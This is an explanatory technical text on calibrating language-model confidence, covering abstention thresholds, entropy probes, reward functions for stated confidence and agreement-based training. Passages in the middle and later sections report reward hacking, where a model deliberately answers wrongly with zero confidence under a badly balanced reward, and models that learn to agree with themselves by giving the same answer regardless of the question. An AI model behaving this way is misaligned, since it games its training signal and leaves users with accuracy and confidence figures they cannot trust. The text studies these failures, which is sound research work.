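A system can use its confidence to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points, and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - c(1-p), \quad\text{which is positive only if}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the system should answer if its confidence exceeds 50%. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. With no penalty, as in tests that only count right answers, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold $t$ and setting the penalty to $t/(1-t)$.

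Following the rule with a badly calibrated confidence can be worse than not answering. Suppose the penalty is 2 points, so the threshold is 67%, and the system reports 80% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time. It will give those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each.

Using too few samples can also lose points when the penalty is high. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 90%, so a system that takes ten samples should answer only if all ten match. If a model's top answer has a probability of 80%, all ten samples will give that answer about 11% of the time. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so that such answers are right 80% of the time, the system will lose an average of 1 point each time it gives one.

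### Predicting the variation from one pass

A developer can build a probe, a simple model that predicts semantic entropy from a network's hidden states, by sampling perhaps ten answers to each of several thousand questions, computing the semantic entropy for each question, and fitting the probe to those values. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers. Once the probe is built, each prediction takes almost no computation beyond the pass the network makes anyway.

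A good probe might even be steadier than the measurements used to train it. If many similar questions each have one answer with a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative, ten samples will often miss the alternative and give an entropy estimate of zero instead of the true 0.33 nats. A probe trained to minimise squared error that can't tell these questions apart would predict the average estimate for all of them, about 0.27 nats, which is slightly too low but not zero.

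An accurate probe has the same weaknesses as the entropy it predicts. If every sample repeats the same error, the probe would predict zero entropy. To show users a percentage, the developer still has to map the predicted entropies to accuracy. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, and further training can change those states, so the developer may have to refit the probe.

### Training a model to state its confidence

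Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to state a confidence with each answer. The model reasons about a question, then gives its answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right},\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

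If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the highest average reward comes from giving the answer most likely to be right.

This reward has a close connection to the abstention rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how to build such rewards by combining abstention games with different thresholds. Suppose the model counts as answering in every game whose threshold $t$ is below $q$, and as staying silent in the rest. If each game has weight $2(1-t)$, the totals for a right and a wrong answer are

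$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

Damani and colleagues used these same two rewards. Overstating confidence is therefore like answering in games where the model should have stayed silent.

A badly balanced reward can encourage deliberate mistakes. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty for miscalibration. An answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn $0.4 - 2 \times 0.24$, or −0.08, on average, even if the model honestly stated its confidence as 40%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so training would favour it. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen on practical datasets.

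#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, but in two-thirds of the examples they left out one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on the standard version of HotpotQA and on six other datasets. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone and tried several ways of getting a confidence from it.

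| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: calibration error | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
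| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Confidence reward, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Scoring the stated confidence as well as correctness had little effect on accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained on both got 62.1% of the questions right, compared with 63.0% for the model trained on correctness alone. The correctness-only model seems to have stated a confidence near 100% almost every time, since its calibration error equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50.

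Token probabilities had the best AUROC on HotpotQA but were badly calibrated. The linear probe was fairly well calibrated on HotpotQA but not on the other datasets. The probe predicted correctness rather than semantic entropy, but an entropy probe could also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

The trained confidence was also the best calibrated on unfamiliar questions, but its average error was still large, at 21 percentage points. For some of these questions, the model gave different answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%, which is inconsistent if only one answer can be right.

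This method takes much less computation than drawing ten samples. On HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness alone wrote 92 tokens per answer, and the new model wrote 249, much of it analysis of its own uncertainty. Without that analysis, the new model wrote 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the model trained on correctness alone.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a similar squared-error score during ordinary fine-tuning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

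#### A stated confidence without varied answers

This kind of training can remove the variation that sampling methods depend on. The reward is highest if the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, an ideally trained model would give it in all ten samples and state 60% confidence each time. The share of matching answers would be 100%, so only the stated confidence would reflect the model's uncertainty.

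Training for correctness alone can also remove variation, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, but it doesn't teach the model to state its confidence. A developer who later returned to rewarding only correctness would also remove the incentive for the model to state its confidence accurately. For stated confidence to stay accurate through further training, developers therefore need to keep scoring it, or at least recheck it after each update.

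### Training for agreement

Some methods directly reward a model for giving consistent answers. The simplest samples several answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the majority. This needs no answer key and can improve accuracy if the majority is usually right, but it also reinforces wrong majority answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

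A model can learn to agree with itself without solving the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered 0 both to a question about a sugar solution and to one about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning contained the right results, but every sample ended in 0, so it earned the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse after long training, in which the model gave the same final answer to almost any prompt. In less extreme cases, agreement can grow faster than accuracy, as *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports for a Qwen model training on AIME problems.

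Accuracy can also rise while the signal disappears. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 70% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 45% of the time, so its average accuracy is 62.5%. The majority answer's share is 70% when that answer is right and 55% when it is wrong, so with enough samples the share separates the two groups. If training raises every majority answer's share to 100% without changing which answer is in the majority, accuracy rises to 70%, but the share is now the same for right and wrong answers.

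*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) reports evidence of a larger improvement. In its method, three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that led to the majority answer and, in the most successful versions, less likely to produce reasoning that led to other answers. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, measured on single answers, from 57.9% to 77.4%. Across the study, agreement among samples rose by as much as 27.6 percentage points.

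They also measured how often at least one of 20 samples was right. In the invented example, that figure would fall from nearly 100% to 70%, because the right answer would disappear from 30 questions. In the study, it rose by as much as 22.4 points on the MATH benchmark. The models were therefore reaching right answers that 20 samples had previously missed. Concentrating probability on the old majority answers can't alone explain that.

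Some of the improvement probably came from finishing answers properly. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters got only 0.5% of GPQA questions right before training and 16.8% after training on three mathematics datasets. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%, so many of the responses before training presumably contained no readable answer. The researchers report that the improvements persisted without the limit.

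In the same study, the simpler majority-vote method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24.5 points for the Qwen model but lowered it by 22.3 and 13.5 points for two Llama models. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without an answer key works. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's existing biases.

Training may change how often the majority answer is correct in an eight-to-two vote, even when both accuracy and agreement rise. A developer who showed users 65% for such a vote would have to grade new answers at each level of agreement. If nearly every vote had become unanimous, grading would give one average accuracy for almost all questions, and users could no longer tell from the share of matching answers which ones to doubt.
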